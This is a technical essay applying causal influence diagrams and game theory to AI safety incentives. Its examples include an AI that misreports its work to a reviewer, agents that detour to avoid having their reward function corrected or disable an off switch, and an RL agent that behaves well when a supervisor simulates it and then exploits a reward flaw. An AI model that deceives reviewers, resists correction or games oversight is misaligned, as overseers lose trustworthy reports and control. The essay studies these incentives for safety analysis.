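$$P^{\pi}(v) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} P(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of a node's parents. The modeller supplies every term in the left-hand product, and the agents supply the terms in the right-hand one.

To work out which policies the agents will choose, the analyst needs a solution concept, which is an assumption about how they choose. The usual one is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could get higher expected utility by changing only its own policy. Hammond and colleagues also allow other assumptions. They give each decision a "rationality relation", which lists the policies the agent might choose given the other agents' policies and the rules of the environment.

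The criterion for control incentives doesn't carry over to a game, because it is defined in terms of the agent's optimal policies, and in a game the AI has no optimal policy until the human's policy is fixed. An analyst can get around this by fixing the human's policy to the one used in a particular equilibrium. This turns the human back into a chance node, so the analyst can test the AI alone, but the verdict holds only for that equilibrium.

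### An AI that reports on its own work

Suppose an AI produces a piece of work that is good with probability 0.6. The AI sees whether it is good and reports either "good" or "bad" to a human reviewer. The reviewer can accept the work, reject it, or check it and then accept it only if it is good. The AI earns 1 if the reviewer accepts the work. The reviewer gets +1 for accepting good work, −1 for accepting bad work and 0 for rejecting, and pays 0.2 for a check. The graph has these arrows:

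- quality → report
- report → reviewer's choice
- quality → outcome
- reviewer's choice → outcome
- outcome → AI's reward

If the reviewer is an agent, the graph also has a node for the reviewer's utility, with arrows from the quality and the reviewer's choice. The graph contains the path report → reviewer's choice → outcome → AI's reward whether the reviewer is an agent or a chance node.

In the first model, the reviewer is a chance node who accepts anything reported as good and rejects the rest. An AI that always reports "good" earns 1 and an honest AI earns 0.6, so misreporting gains 0.4. The AI also has an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's choice, since its reward would fall from 1 to 0 if the reviewer responded as they would to a report of "bad".

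A reviewer modelled as an agent would not keep accepting everything. The table shows what each side expects to earn if the reviewer rejects anything reported as bad.

| Reviewer's response to "good" | AI always reports "good": AI, reviewer | AI reports honestly: AI, reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Check | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.48 |
| Reject | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI always reports "good", the reviewer does best by checking, which earns the reviewer 0.4 rather than 0.2. The AI then earns 0.6, the same as it would earn by being honest with a reviewer who checks. The AI's policy of always reporting "good" and the reviewer's policy of checking form a Nash equilibrium.

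The game has other equilibria, but the reviewer never accepts bad work in any of them. If a fraction $p$ of the work that arrives with a certain report is good, accepting it unchecked earns the reviewer $2p - 1$ on average and checking earns $p - 0.2$, so the reviewer accepts without a check only if $p$ is at least 0.8. Now suppose that in some equilibrium the AI sometimes gets bad work accepted by sending one of the two reports. At least 80% of the work with that report must be good. Only 60% of all work is good, so the AI must also use the other report, and less than 60% of the work with it is good. The AI is therefore using both reports for bad work, which makes sense only if both are equally likely to get it accepted. But the reviewer never accepts work with the other report unchecked, because less than 80% of that work is good, so no such equilibrium exists.

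Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium either. If the AI were honest, the reviewer would have no need to check and would stop, and the AI would then gain by calling bad work good.

Although the AI gains nothing by misreporting in equilibrium, it may still have a control incentive. Suppose the reviewer checks work reported as good and rejects work reported as bad. The AI must then report good work truthfully to get it accepted, so its report earns it reward by changing the reviewer's choice, which is all a control incentive requires. In another equilibrium, the AI always reports "good" and the reviewer plans to check the work whatever the report is. The report then doesn't affect the reviewer's choice, so the AI has no control incentive on it. The same game with the same numbers gives two verdicts, depending on how the reviewer would respond to a "bad" report, which the AI never sends. An analyst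 who wants to know whether the AI gains by deceiving the reviewer should therefore calculate that gain directly.

### Several equilibria, several answers

A game can have many equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues answer a question about it with a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, unless the question asks about "every equilibrium" or "some equilibrium". A claim that a system is safe usually has to hold in every equilibrium. In every equilibrium of the reporting game, the reviewer never accepts bad work, but the AI has a control incentive in at least one of them.

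A stricter solution concept can shrink the set of solutions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* illustrates this with a game in which a country threatens to retaliate if an adversary attacks. The country either commits to the threat or bluffs, and the adversary sees which before deciding whether to attack. If the country commits, an attack gives both sides −1,000, while no attack gives the country 1 and the adversary −1. If the country bluffs, an attack gives the country −1 and the adversary 1, while no attack gives both sides 0.

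In one Nash equilibrium, the adversary plans to attack whatever happens, so the country bluffs and suffers the attack. But the adversary would never carry out this plan against a committed country, since it would lose 1,000 by attacking and only 1 by holding back. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires best responses in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that the players never reach, so it excludes empty threats like this one. In the only equilibrium left, the country commits and the adversary holds back. An analyst would therefore call an attack possible under Nash equilibrium but rule it out under subgame perfection. But subgame perfection doesn't settle the reporting game. The reviewer chooses without knowing the quality of the work, so no self-contained part of the game starts at that choice.

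### Changing the game before or after policies are chosen

When the human is modelled as an agent, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the human learns of it before choosing a policy. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents learn of it before this choice, and post-policy if it comes too late for them to adapt. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, and its effects can spread along the arrows to the agents' policies. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable and leaves all policies unchanged.

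Suppose the AI's work becomes harder to evaluate, so that a check subtracts 0.5 from the reviewer's payoff instead of 0.2. If the change comes after the policies are set, the reviewer keeps checking and earns 0.1, while the AI still earns 0.6. If the reviewer knows about the change beforehand, the best response to an AI that always reports "good" is to accept everything, which earns the reviewer 0.2. The AI then earns 1, and the reviewer knowingly accepts bad work 40% of the time. The switch happens at 0.4, so a strategic reviewer protects against misreporting only when a check subtracts less than that.

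Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with Michael Spence's model of the job market. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and getting a degree lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away, but it sees only whether an applicant has a degree. If someone forces a worker to get a degree without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5. It is −1.5 in an equilibrium where nobody chooses to get a degree and the firm would reject anyone who had one. If the firm knows in advance that every worker has to get a degree, it does best to hire everyone, so the worker's expected payoff can only be 3.5.

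An intervention can also be visible to some agents and hidden from others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to these cases and shows that a reward can make the outcome worse when only some agents know about it. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, both defect and serve two years each. The game's designer then lets both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Cooperating is now a reasonable choice for Alice if Bob cooperates too, but Bob, unaware of the change, still defects. If Alice cooperates half the time, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

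The test for a control incentive works like a post-policy intervention. It changes one of the AI's choices while holding everyone's policy fixed. In the reporting game, this measures what the AI would gain from one false report. Any gain from being known to make false reports falls outside the test, because it depends on the AI's policy.

### Committing to a policy

An AI that can commit to a policy and show it to the reviewer does better than in any equilibrium of the reporting game. Suppose it always reports good work as good, and also reports 37.5% of bad work as good. It then reports "good" 75% of the time, and 80% of the work with that report is good. At that share, the reviewer is just willing to accept without checking, and with slightly fewer false reports would strictly prefer to. The AI earns 0.75, compared with 0.6 in every equilibrium without commitment, and 15% of all work is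 bad work that the reviewer accepts.

The result that a strategic reviewer never accepts bad work depends on the AI being unable to commit to a policy. That assumption may be wrong for a system whose developers train it once, freeze it and publish its error rates. If training favoured policies according to how informed reviewers respond to them, the finished system would be in the same position as an agent that has committed.

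Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention that fixes an agent's policy before the others choose theirs. They use a two-player game in which a leader picks T or B and a follower picks L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and picks L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. Committing to a coin flip between T and B gives the leader 3.5 on average, and committing to T with probability two-thirds gives about 3.67, the most the leader can get.

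All of these gains depend on the follower knowing about the commitment, because they come entirely from how the follower's policy responds to the leader's. If the leader secretly commits to B, the follower still picks L, and the leader gets only 1 under the payoffs in the table. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the leader's payoff from T.)

### Influence without a path

In the reporting game, the graph has a path through the human even though misreporting gains nothing in equilibrium. The opposite error is also possible, because an AI can influence a human even when the graph has no path from the AI's decision to its utility. Kenton and colleagues call this structure a non-descendant utility. One agent's choice affects only the other agent's utility, and the other agent's choice affects the first agent's utility.

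Suppose an AI keeps either tidy or messy records, and an auditor must decide whether to audit the AI without having seen the records. An audit is worth 1 to the auditor if the records are tidy and −1 if they are messy, because messy records waste the auditor's time. The AI gets 1 if there is no audit and 0 if there is one. The graph has arrows from the records to the auditor's utility and from the audit decision to both agents' utilities. No path leads from the records to the audit decision or to the AI's utility, so applying the path condition to the AI would rule out a control incentive on the audit.

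This is right in one sense. Making today's records messy won't stop today's audit, because the auditor has already decided. But if the auditor knows that the AI always keeps messy records, auditing is pointless, so the AI avoids an audit and gets a utility of 1. If the auditor knows that the AI keeps tidy records, it audits and the AI gets 0. The AI's policy therefore influences the auditor's policy, which affects the audit decision and, through it, the AI's utility. A mechanised graph shows this route, which is missing from an ordinary graph.

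Whether the AI would use this route depends on how it acquired its policy. With the auditor's policy held fixed, tidy and messy records earn the AI the same reward, so under Nash equilibrium it has no reason to prefer either. Kenton and colleagues likewise assume that agents do not use influence of this kind, and their method for identifying agents then labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. They leave open which agents would learn to influence their utility through their policy. A plausible candidate is an AI whose training compares whole policies, with auditors who have time to learn what each policy is like. Such an AI could learn to keep messy records even though the path condition indicates no incentive.

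The error is related to the one in the actor-critic example, where the diagram treated an adaptive component as fixed. Here, though, the analyst also has to add the policies to the graph as mechanism variables, because the ordinary graph of the game has no path even with the auditor as an agent.

### Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Reward modelling, which learns the AI's reward from a person's feedback, differs in exactly this choice of node type from another proposal for teaching an AI what people want, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a person and an AI act in the same environment and share the same rewards, but only the person knows what is rewarded, so the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues, in their comparison of safety frameworks, draw the feedback in reward modelling as chance nodes and the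 person's actions in CIRL as decisions. They remark that the two are closely related if one reads the person's actions as data, but that the arrows differ too:

| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Human's contribution | Feedback (chance nodes) | Actions (decision nodes) |
| What it affects directly | Later rewards | The next state of the environment |
| How preferences affect rewards | Through the feedback | Directly |
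| Does the AI see its rewards? | Yes | No |

We can separate the effect of node type from the effect of the arrows by turning the human's actions in CIRL into chance nodes and keeping the arrows the same. Suppose the AI chooses a single action and its later actions follow a fixed rule. The AI can still affect what the human does by changing the state of the environment, and the human's actions still affect later states and rewards. But rewards still depend directly on the human's preferences, which the AI cannot change, so it can't gain by changing what counts as rewarding.

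Suppose we treat the feedback in reward modelling as decisions by a person with their own utility. The path action → feedback → later reward remains. An alert person might notice flattery and rate it lower, which would reduce what the AI gains from it, as checking does in the reporting game. But the AI's reward would still depend on what the person could be led to say. So CIRL's protection against corrupted feedback comes from the arrow from preferences to reward, not from the node type. That arrow is hard to build because no real system can read the preferences directly.

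Modelling the person as a chance node or as a strategic agent changes how much they can teach the AI. Suppose a person makes a drink while a robot watches, and the robot then serves a second drink, either coffee or juice. Everyone values tea at 10. Half of people value coffee at 8 and juice at 0, and the other half value juice at 8 and coffee at 0. If the person is a chance node who always makes their favourite drink, they make tea. The robot learns nothing and guesses, for an average total of 10 + 4 = 14. If the person is an agent who knows that the robot is learning, then in one equilibrium they make coffee or juice to show which one they like, for a total of 8 + 8 = 16. In a better equilibrium, which averages 17, coffee drinkers make tea, juice drinkers make juice, and the robot takes tea to mean "serve me coffee". But this works only if both sides expect that convention, and a robot that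 expects it will wrongly serve coffee to a juice drinker who simply makes their favourite drink, tea.

Because the human and the robot share a goal, they are also hard to tell apart from the outside, and Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying agents merges them into one. An analyst who classifies the nodes by experiment could therefore fail to distinguish the AI from the person it is meant to serve.

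### When people adapt and when they don't

The best reason to draw a person as an agent is that people often adapt. Reviewers start checking when they discover that a system calls everything good, so a diagram with a fixed reviewer will overstate what the system can gain. It will also wrongly predict the effects of design changes. In the reporting game, a fixed rule of checking everything reported as good would be right when a check lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.2, but wrong when it lowers the payoff by more than 0.4, because reviewers then stop checking.

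But a best response requires the person to know the AI's policy. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of how people strategically adapt to algorithms that make decisions about them, notes that people seldom have full information about the rules in use. Researchers have proposed several models of partial information, but the survey finds that none has become standard. A reviewer who has seen only a few of the AI's reports also has partial information about its policy, and may keep accepting the reports for some time.

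People may also settle for a choice that is good enough. Hammond and colleagues note that a rationality relation can represent this by allowing any policy whose expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response's. In the reporting game, accepting everything earns the reviewer 0.2 less than checking. A reviewer with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ might therefore accept everything, in which case an AI that always reports "good" would earn 1 again. Modelling the reviewer as an agent removes the gain from misreporting only if the reviewer's policy is also close enough to the best response.

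Having mostly careful reviewers does not remove the AI's incentive to misreport. Suppose a fraction $g$ of reviewers accept anything reported as good, while the rest respond strategically, and the AI can't tell which kind it faces. Always reporting "good" earns the same as honesty against the strategic reviewers, because they check, and 0.4 more against the others. The expected gain from misreporting is therefore $0.4g$, which is positive for any $g > 0$. To show that a system has nothing to gain by deceiving people, an analyst has to assume that all of them respond strategically.

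Some influence bypasses a person's judgement. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a recommender tries to maximise how long a user watches. The user prefers either comedy or drama, but will also watch addictive content whatever their preference. Showing what the user prefers and showing addictive content are both optimal. The paper then considers a hypothetical user who watches only what they prefer, represented as an intervention on the rule for watching. Under that intervention, addictive content is no longer optimal. Modelling the user as a chance node lets the analyst represent a specific weakness and see which of the AI's policies depend on it. Modelling the user as maximising a utility function could remove the weakness from the diagram.

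A related problem arises when the AI changes what a person wants, because a causal game gives each agent a fixed utility function. The analyst can add a chance node for the person's current preferences and let utility depend on it, but must then decide whether a person with altered preferences is better off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an incentive to influence a person's reward function more broadly than an instrumental control incentive. Its definition can include influence that occurs in the environment even when the training setup gives the AI no reason to seek it, which the usual analysis would call an accidental side effect. This is more cautious, but it no longer separates an AI that gains by changing people from one that changes them without gaining.

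Simplicity is another reason to use chance nodes. Some proposals use AI systems from earlier rounds of training to help people give feedback. Everitt and colleagues considered drawing these systems as agents, but found that this complicated the diagrams without adding much insight. In their diagram of debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a user decides who wins, the two systems are agents but the user's judgement is a chance node. The diagram can therefore show the systems competing to persuade the user, but it can't show the user becoming suspicious of a persuasive trick.

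Most recent diagrams that include a human evaluator also give the evaluator a fixed rule. In *MONA*'s diagram, one of the AI's rewards is an overseer's approval, and the AI can have a control incentive on that approval through the path action → state → approval. Carey proves that an AI in a "shutdown game" will not harm its human overseer if the AI is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. This proof assumes vigilance, whereas in the reporting game the reviewer chooses whether to be vigilant and stops when checking becomes too burdensome.

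*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the evaluator a node and a limited view of the world, so the evaluator may not be able to see the truth. The AI answers a question, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe rather than those the AI believes. The paper describes developers as agents with limited knowledge, but the evaluator in its model always rewards answers that match its best guess and never becomes warier of the AI. The paper also assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, though a footnote suggests giving the evaluator its own model, which could be wrong. This would require a more general kind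 of game.

Kenton and colleagues observe that people can be "almost perfectly agentic in some contexts, while manipulable like tools in others". Their definition of an agent suggests a way to tell which case applies. The analyst can change the consequences of a person's choices, make sure the person knows, and see whether their behaviour changes. In the reporting game, the experimenter could raise the penalty for accepting bad work, or tell reviewers that the AI now calls everything good. If reviewers start checking more, the reviewer should be a decision node. If their behaviour doesn't change, a chance node is a better description, and the 0.4 that the AI gains by misreporting is real.

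## One time step or many

Suppose a recommender chooses between two posts. A tailored post matches what the user already likes. It gets a click with probability 0.6, and the probability of a click on the user's next visit is also 0.6. A polarising post gets a click with probability 0.5, but it hardens the user's opinions, which raises the probability of a click on the next visit to 0.9. The opinions change after the first click, so the change can affect only the second.

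A diagram with one time step contains the post, the first click and the opinion that the post leaves behind. No path leads from that opinion to the click, so the graph rules out a control incentive on opinion. The tailored post gets more expected clicks, 0.6 against 0.5. A diagram with two steps contains the path post → opinion → second click. If the recommender maximises total clicks, it now chooses the polarising post, which gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected clicks against 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The recommender also has a control incentive on opinion, because the chance of a second click would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 if the polarising post left the user with the same opinion as the tailored post.

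This comparison changes both the number of steps in the diagram and the number of steps the objective covers, and the verdict on opinion depends on both. The analyst chooses how many steps the diagram shows, but how developers trained the system determines how many the objective covers.

| | Training counts only the next click | Training counts both clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram shows one step | Ruled out, correctly | Ruled out, wrongly |
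| Diagram shows two steps | Ruled out, correctly | Possible |

If the diagram shows two steps but training counts only the next click, the second click is a chance node. The diagram then shows that posts change later clicks, but that this change doesn't affect the recommender's reward. The opposite mismatch, a one-step diagram of a system whose training counts both clicks, is dangerous because the analysis finds no incentive to polarise users even though polarising them increases the system's reward.

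Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The polarising post earns more total discounted reward when $0.5 + 0.9\gamma > 0.6 + 0.6\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ is above one third. The two-step graph gives the same verdict for every $\gamma$ above zero, so the analyst cannot use it to determine whether a particular discount makes polarising users worthwhile.

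A longer objective does not always favour the polarising post either. Suppose polarised users tire of the site, so that their chance of clicking on a third visit is 0.1 rather than 0.6. The tailored post then again gets more expected clicks over three visits, 1.8 to 1.5. *MONA* gives a starker example, in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best route and collects a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

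### How many steps a diagram needs

Adding steps to a diagram never removes a path, as long as the old nodes and arrows stay in place and the old utility nodes still count. A control incentive that is possible in a short diagram therefore remains possible in a longer one. But a verdict that rules out an incentive can change, as it did for the recommender, so the analyst needs to know when it is safe to stop adding steps.

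We can work out a limit. Suppose every step has the same $n$ variables and the same arrows, and each arrow stays within a step or runs to the next one. Take any path from the first decision to a variable X. If the path visits the same kind of variable twice, say the user's mood at step 3 and again at step 6, we can cut out the part in between and move the rest of the path three steps earlier. The moved arrows exist because every step has the same arrows. After all such cuts, the path visits each kind of variable at most once, so it has at most $n - 1$ arrows and reaches X by step $n$. The same argument applies to the path from X to utility, which takes at most another $n - 1$ steps. The total is

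$$1 + (n-1) + (n-1) = 2n - 1.$$

If a diagram with $2n - 1$ steps has no path from the first decision through X to utility, a diagram with more steps has none either.

This limit depends on several conditions:

- The variables and arrows must be the same at every step. A fixed quantity, such as a user's lasting preferences, can meet this condition as a variable that each step copies from the one before.
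- No arrow may skip a step. If arrows can span up to $k$ steps, the limit becomes $1 + 2k(n-1)$.
- The objective must count utility at every step. Cutting a path makes it end earlier, and this is no help if only the last step of a long episode earns reward.
- The question must be about X at some step or other. Whether the agent can gain by controlling the user's mood at step 50 in particular requires a diagram that reaches step 50.

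Reward modelling breaks the rule about skipping steps, because each reward depends on all the feedback so far. An analyst can fix this by adding a node at each step for the reward model, which combines the previous reward model with the latest feedback.

Published diagrams usually stop at three steps. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues say they show three to make the repeating pattern obvious. They call the number "an arbitrary choice" and intend the diagram to stand for any number of steps. In the paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call three a "sweet spot" that shows how steps interact while keeping the diagram readable.

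Three time steps are usually enough for these diagrams. The diagram with a modifiable reward function has four kinds of variable (state, reward parameter, action and reward), so the limit is seven steps. But the first action already affects the state and the reward parameter at step 2, and each of these affects the reward at that step. A third step is still useful because it is the first in which the agent's second action has a consequence.

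A diagram needs more steps to capture slower influence. Suppose a post at step 1 changes a user's habits at step 2, the habits change who the user's friends are at step 3, the friends change the user's opinions at step 4, and the opinions change clicks at step 5. A diagram with three or four steps would rule out an incentive to control opinions. With five kinds of variable, under the limit, the analyst should check up to nine steps before accepting that verdict.

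An analyst can also model repeated steps without drawing each one. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe a causal model of a single period and a rule that says which variables at the end of one period become the starting variables of the next. Their examples show that the rule can omit a variable that later periods depend on. For a consumer who saves part of an income, the rule needs to carry forward only the amount saved. If the consumer also forms habits, so that heavy spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later, the rule must carry past consumption forward too. A recommender model that carried forward only the platform's record of the user would likewise lose the path through the user's opinion, however many periods the analyst ran.

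### Who makes the later decisions

A second time step usually brings a second decision. The analyst can model the decisions with one node for the whole policy, separate decision nodes that belong to one agent, or separate agents that each make one decision.

If the diagram has a single policy node, the single-decision criteria still apply. But everything that any action could affect is then downstream of the policy. Suppose the recommender picks one post on Monday and another on Tuesday. Tuesday's post can't affect the user's opinion on Monday, yet that opinion is downstream of the policy that chose both posts. The verdict therefore no longer shows which choice gives the system its influence.

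Separate decisions by one agent show when each choice happens, but the path condition is then no longer complete. Suppose the first post sets the colour of a banner. The recommender sees the banner before it picks the second post, and clicks depend only on the second post. The graph has the path first post → banner → second post → clicks. But some second post is best whatever the colour of the banner, so at least one optimal policy ignores the banner. A control incentive has to hold under every optimal policy, so no choice of numbers on this graph produces one. (A missing path still rules out an incentive, because influence has no other way to travel.)

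If another agent picks the second post, the first agent can no longer rely on that choice to serve its own goal. The other agent might want a post that matches the banner, and the first agent would then gain by setting the banner to the colour of the post it wants picked. The arrows are the same in both drawings, but the verdict depends on whether the two decisions share a goal.

Researchers have extended some of the graphical criteria to diagrams with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a test for whether an agent could benefit from observing a variable. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if one can find the best rule for the last decision without knowing the rules for earlier ones, then do the same for the decision before it, and so on. According to the paper, the only earlier attempt at a complete criterion for several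 decisions failed, partly because it held the wrong set of variables fixed.

The new criterion still leaves two gaps for safety analysis. It covers the benefit of observing a variable but not the benefit of changing one, which is what a control incentive concerns. It also excludes diagrams in which the best decision rules depend on each other, which can happen when an agent forgets. For example, an agent that will not remember today's observations may leave itself a coded message, and the best way to write it depends on how the agent will read it tomorrow.

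### Agents whose goals can change

The choice between one agent and several matters most when an agent's goal might change, for example because people can update the program that computes its reward. A standard reinforcement learner may gain by tampering with that program, as it does in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent predicts future states but scores them with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ is the implemented reward function at step $t$, an agent planning at step $k$ replaces the standard objective on the left with the one on the right:

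$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges its present plan by its current reward function, so changing the function to give higher numbers later doesn't help.

The agent can still become time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything new about the world. An agent rewarded for rocks might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then receive an update and spend the next few clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Benthall and Lujan describe a similar problem in economics, where work going back to Robert Strotz studies people whose discount rates change over time, so that a savings plan that looks best today no longer looks best tomorrow.

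An agent can plan for its own change of goal or plan as if the change won't happen. Everitt and colleagues draw an agent that plans for the change as a series of agents, one for each step, each with its own reward function. The diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

where $R_3$ is the reward as judged by the agent at step 1. By keeping its reward function unchanged, that agent ensures that its successor will pursue the same goal. If certain other arrows are absent, preserving the reward function is the only reason this kind of agent can have to influence it.

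In the diagram for an agent that plans as if it will keep control, one agent makes all the decisions, and it bases them all on the reward function it has now. No path leads from later reward functions to the agent's rewards, so the graph rules out an incentive to change or protect those functions.

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where visiting the user's square switches the reward from rocks to diamonds, illustrates the difference. Suppose that, counting only the final step, the agent can bring in two rocks if the reward doesn't switch and would bring in one diamond if it does. The current reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. An agent that plans for the switch expects +2 if it avoids the user and −1 if it doesn't, so it takes a detour around the user unless the detour lowers its reward by more than 3. An agent that plans as if it will keep control expects +2 on either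 route, so it takes the shorter one.

Everitt and colleagues report these outcomes for optimal agents:

| Agent | Reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Changes it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, plans for the change | Preserves it by avoiding the user | Rocks |
| Current reward function, plans as if in control | Leaves it alone and lets the user correct it | Diamonds, as intended |

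The agent in the last row has no reason to seek the user out, so the good outcome depends partly on the user's square being on the agent's route. The agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the better design depends on whether guarding the reward function against accidental damage matters more than letting the user change it.

An analyst can't choose between these diagrams for convenience, because they describe agents that behave differently. An analyst who used a diagram with one agent in control throughout would find no problem with a system that plans ahead to avoid being corrected.

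### Which learning algorithms plan around interference

Developers rarely specify how an agent should reason about its future self, so the learning algorithm they pick determines this. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this for agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. They distinguish between an agent avoiding overrides by steering towards states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch, and an agent changing its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in.

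They compared four algorithms. Three of them estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and repeatedly move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $S'$:

- Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, $\max_{a'} Q(S', a')$, as if nobody could override it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the supervisor would let it happen.
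- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, including any override.
- Evolution strategies estimate no such values. They vary the whole policy and keep the variants that earn more reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided that they try every action in every state often enough. These algorithms behave like the agent that plans as if it will keep control. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it resembles a series of agents that each plan for what comes next. Its objective can't be drawn as a diagram with a single decision, and in some environments it has no solution. Evolution strategies fit the diagram with one node for the policy, because they optimise the whole policy at once, including how it looks to a supervisor.

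In their main experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave each agent a choice between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task properly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. In reality, the same actions earned 2 and 3. Whenever an agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in 100 separate runs, and all runs of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from those policies.

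| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this by behaving well when simulated and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

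Ignoring overrides is not always safer. In two further gridworlds, the researchers trained the agents for 100 million steps, with 15 runs each. One had an off switch that the agent could disable. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking it made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

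An algorithm can handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly if its designers model them differently. For the whisky, they would record the move the drunk agent intended and treat the stumble as part of the environment. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. Whether a disturbance belongs to the agent's action or to its environment is a modelling choice, and here that choice changes what the trained agent does. Designers cannot treat interference as part of the environment when it depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does when a supervisor simulates the agent first.

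These environments are small enough for an algorithm to store a separate value for every state and action. They show that Q-learning and evolution strategies need different diagrams, but not which diagram fits a large language model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Short-sighted training that rewards planning ahead

A diagram with utility at only the next step can be wrong even when the system's objective covers only that step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this early on in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied systems that could do better by changing their own future inputs, such as a recommender that drives away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if training can lead the system to act on it.

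Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with a discount factor of zero should ignore the next step and defect, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

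A basic learning algorithm passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each one still had a discount factor of zero, because the selection process favoured agents whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their rewards. Agents also cooperated when the researchers replaced population-based training with a different outer algorithm that maximised reward over several steps.

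Q-learning sometimes failed even without an outer process. In three of five runs, an agent with a discount factor of zero cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the agent's data. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly sees defection follow defection, with a reward of −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, with a reward of 0. It can then estimate that cooperation is as good as defection, although defecting would earn more at any given step.

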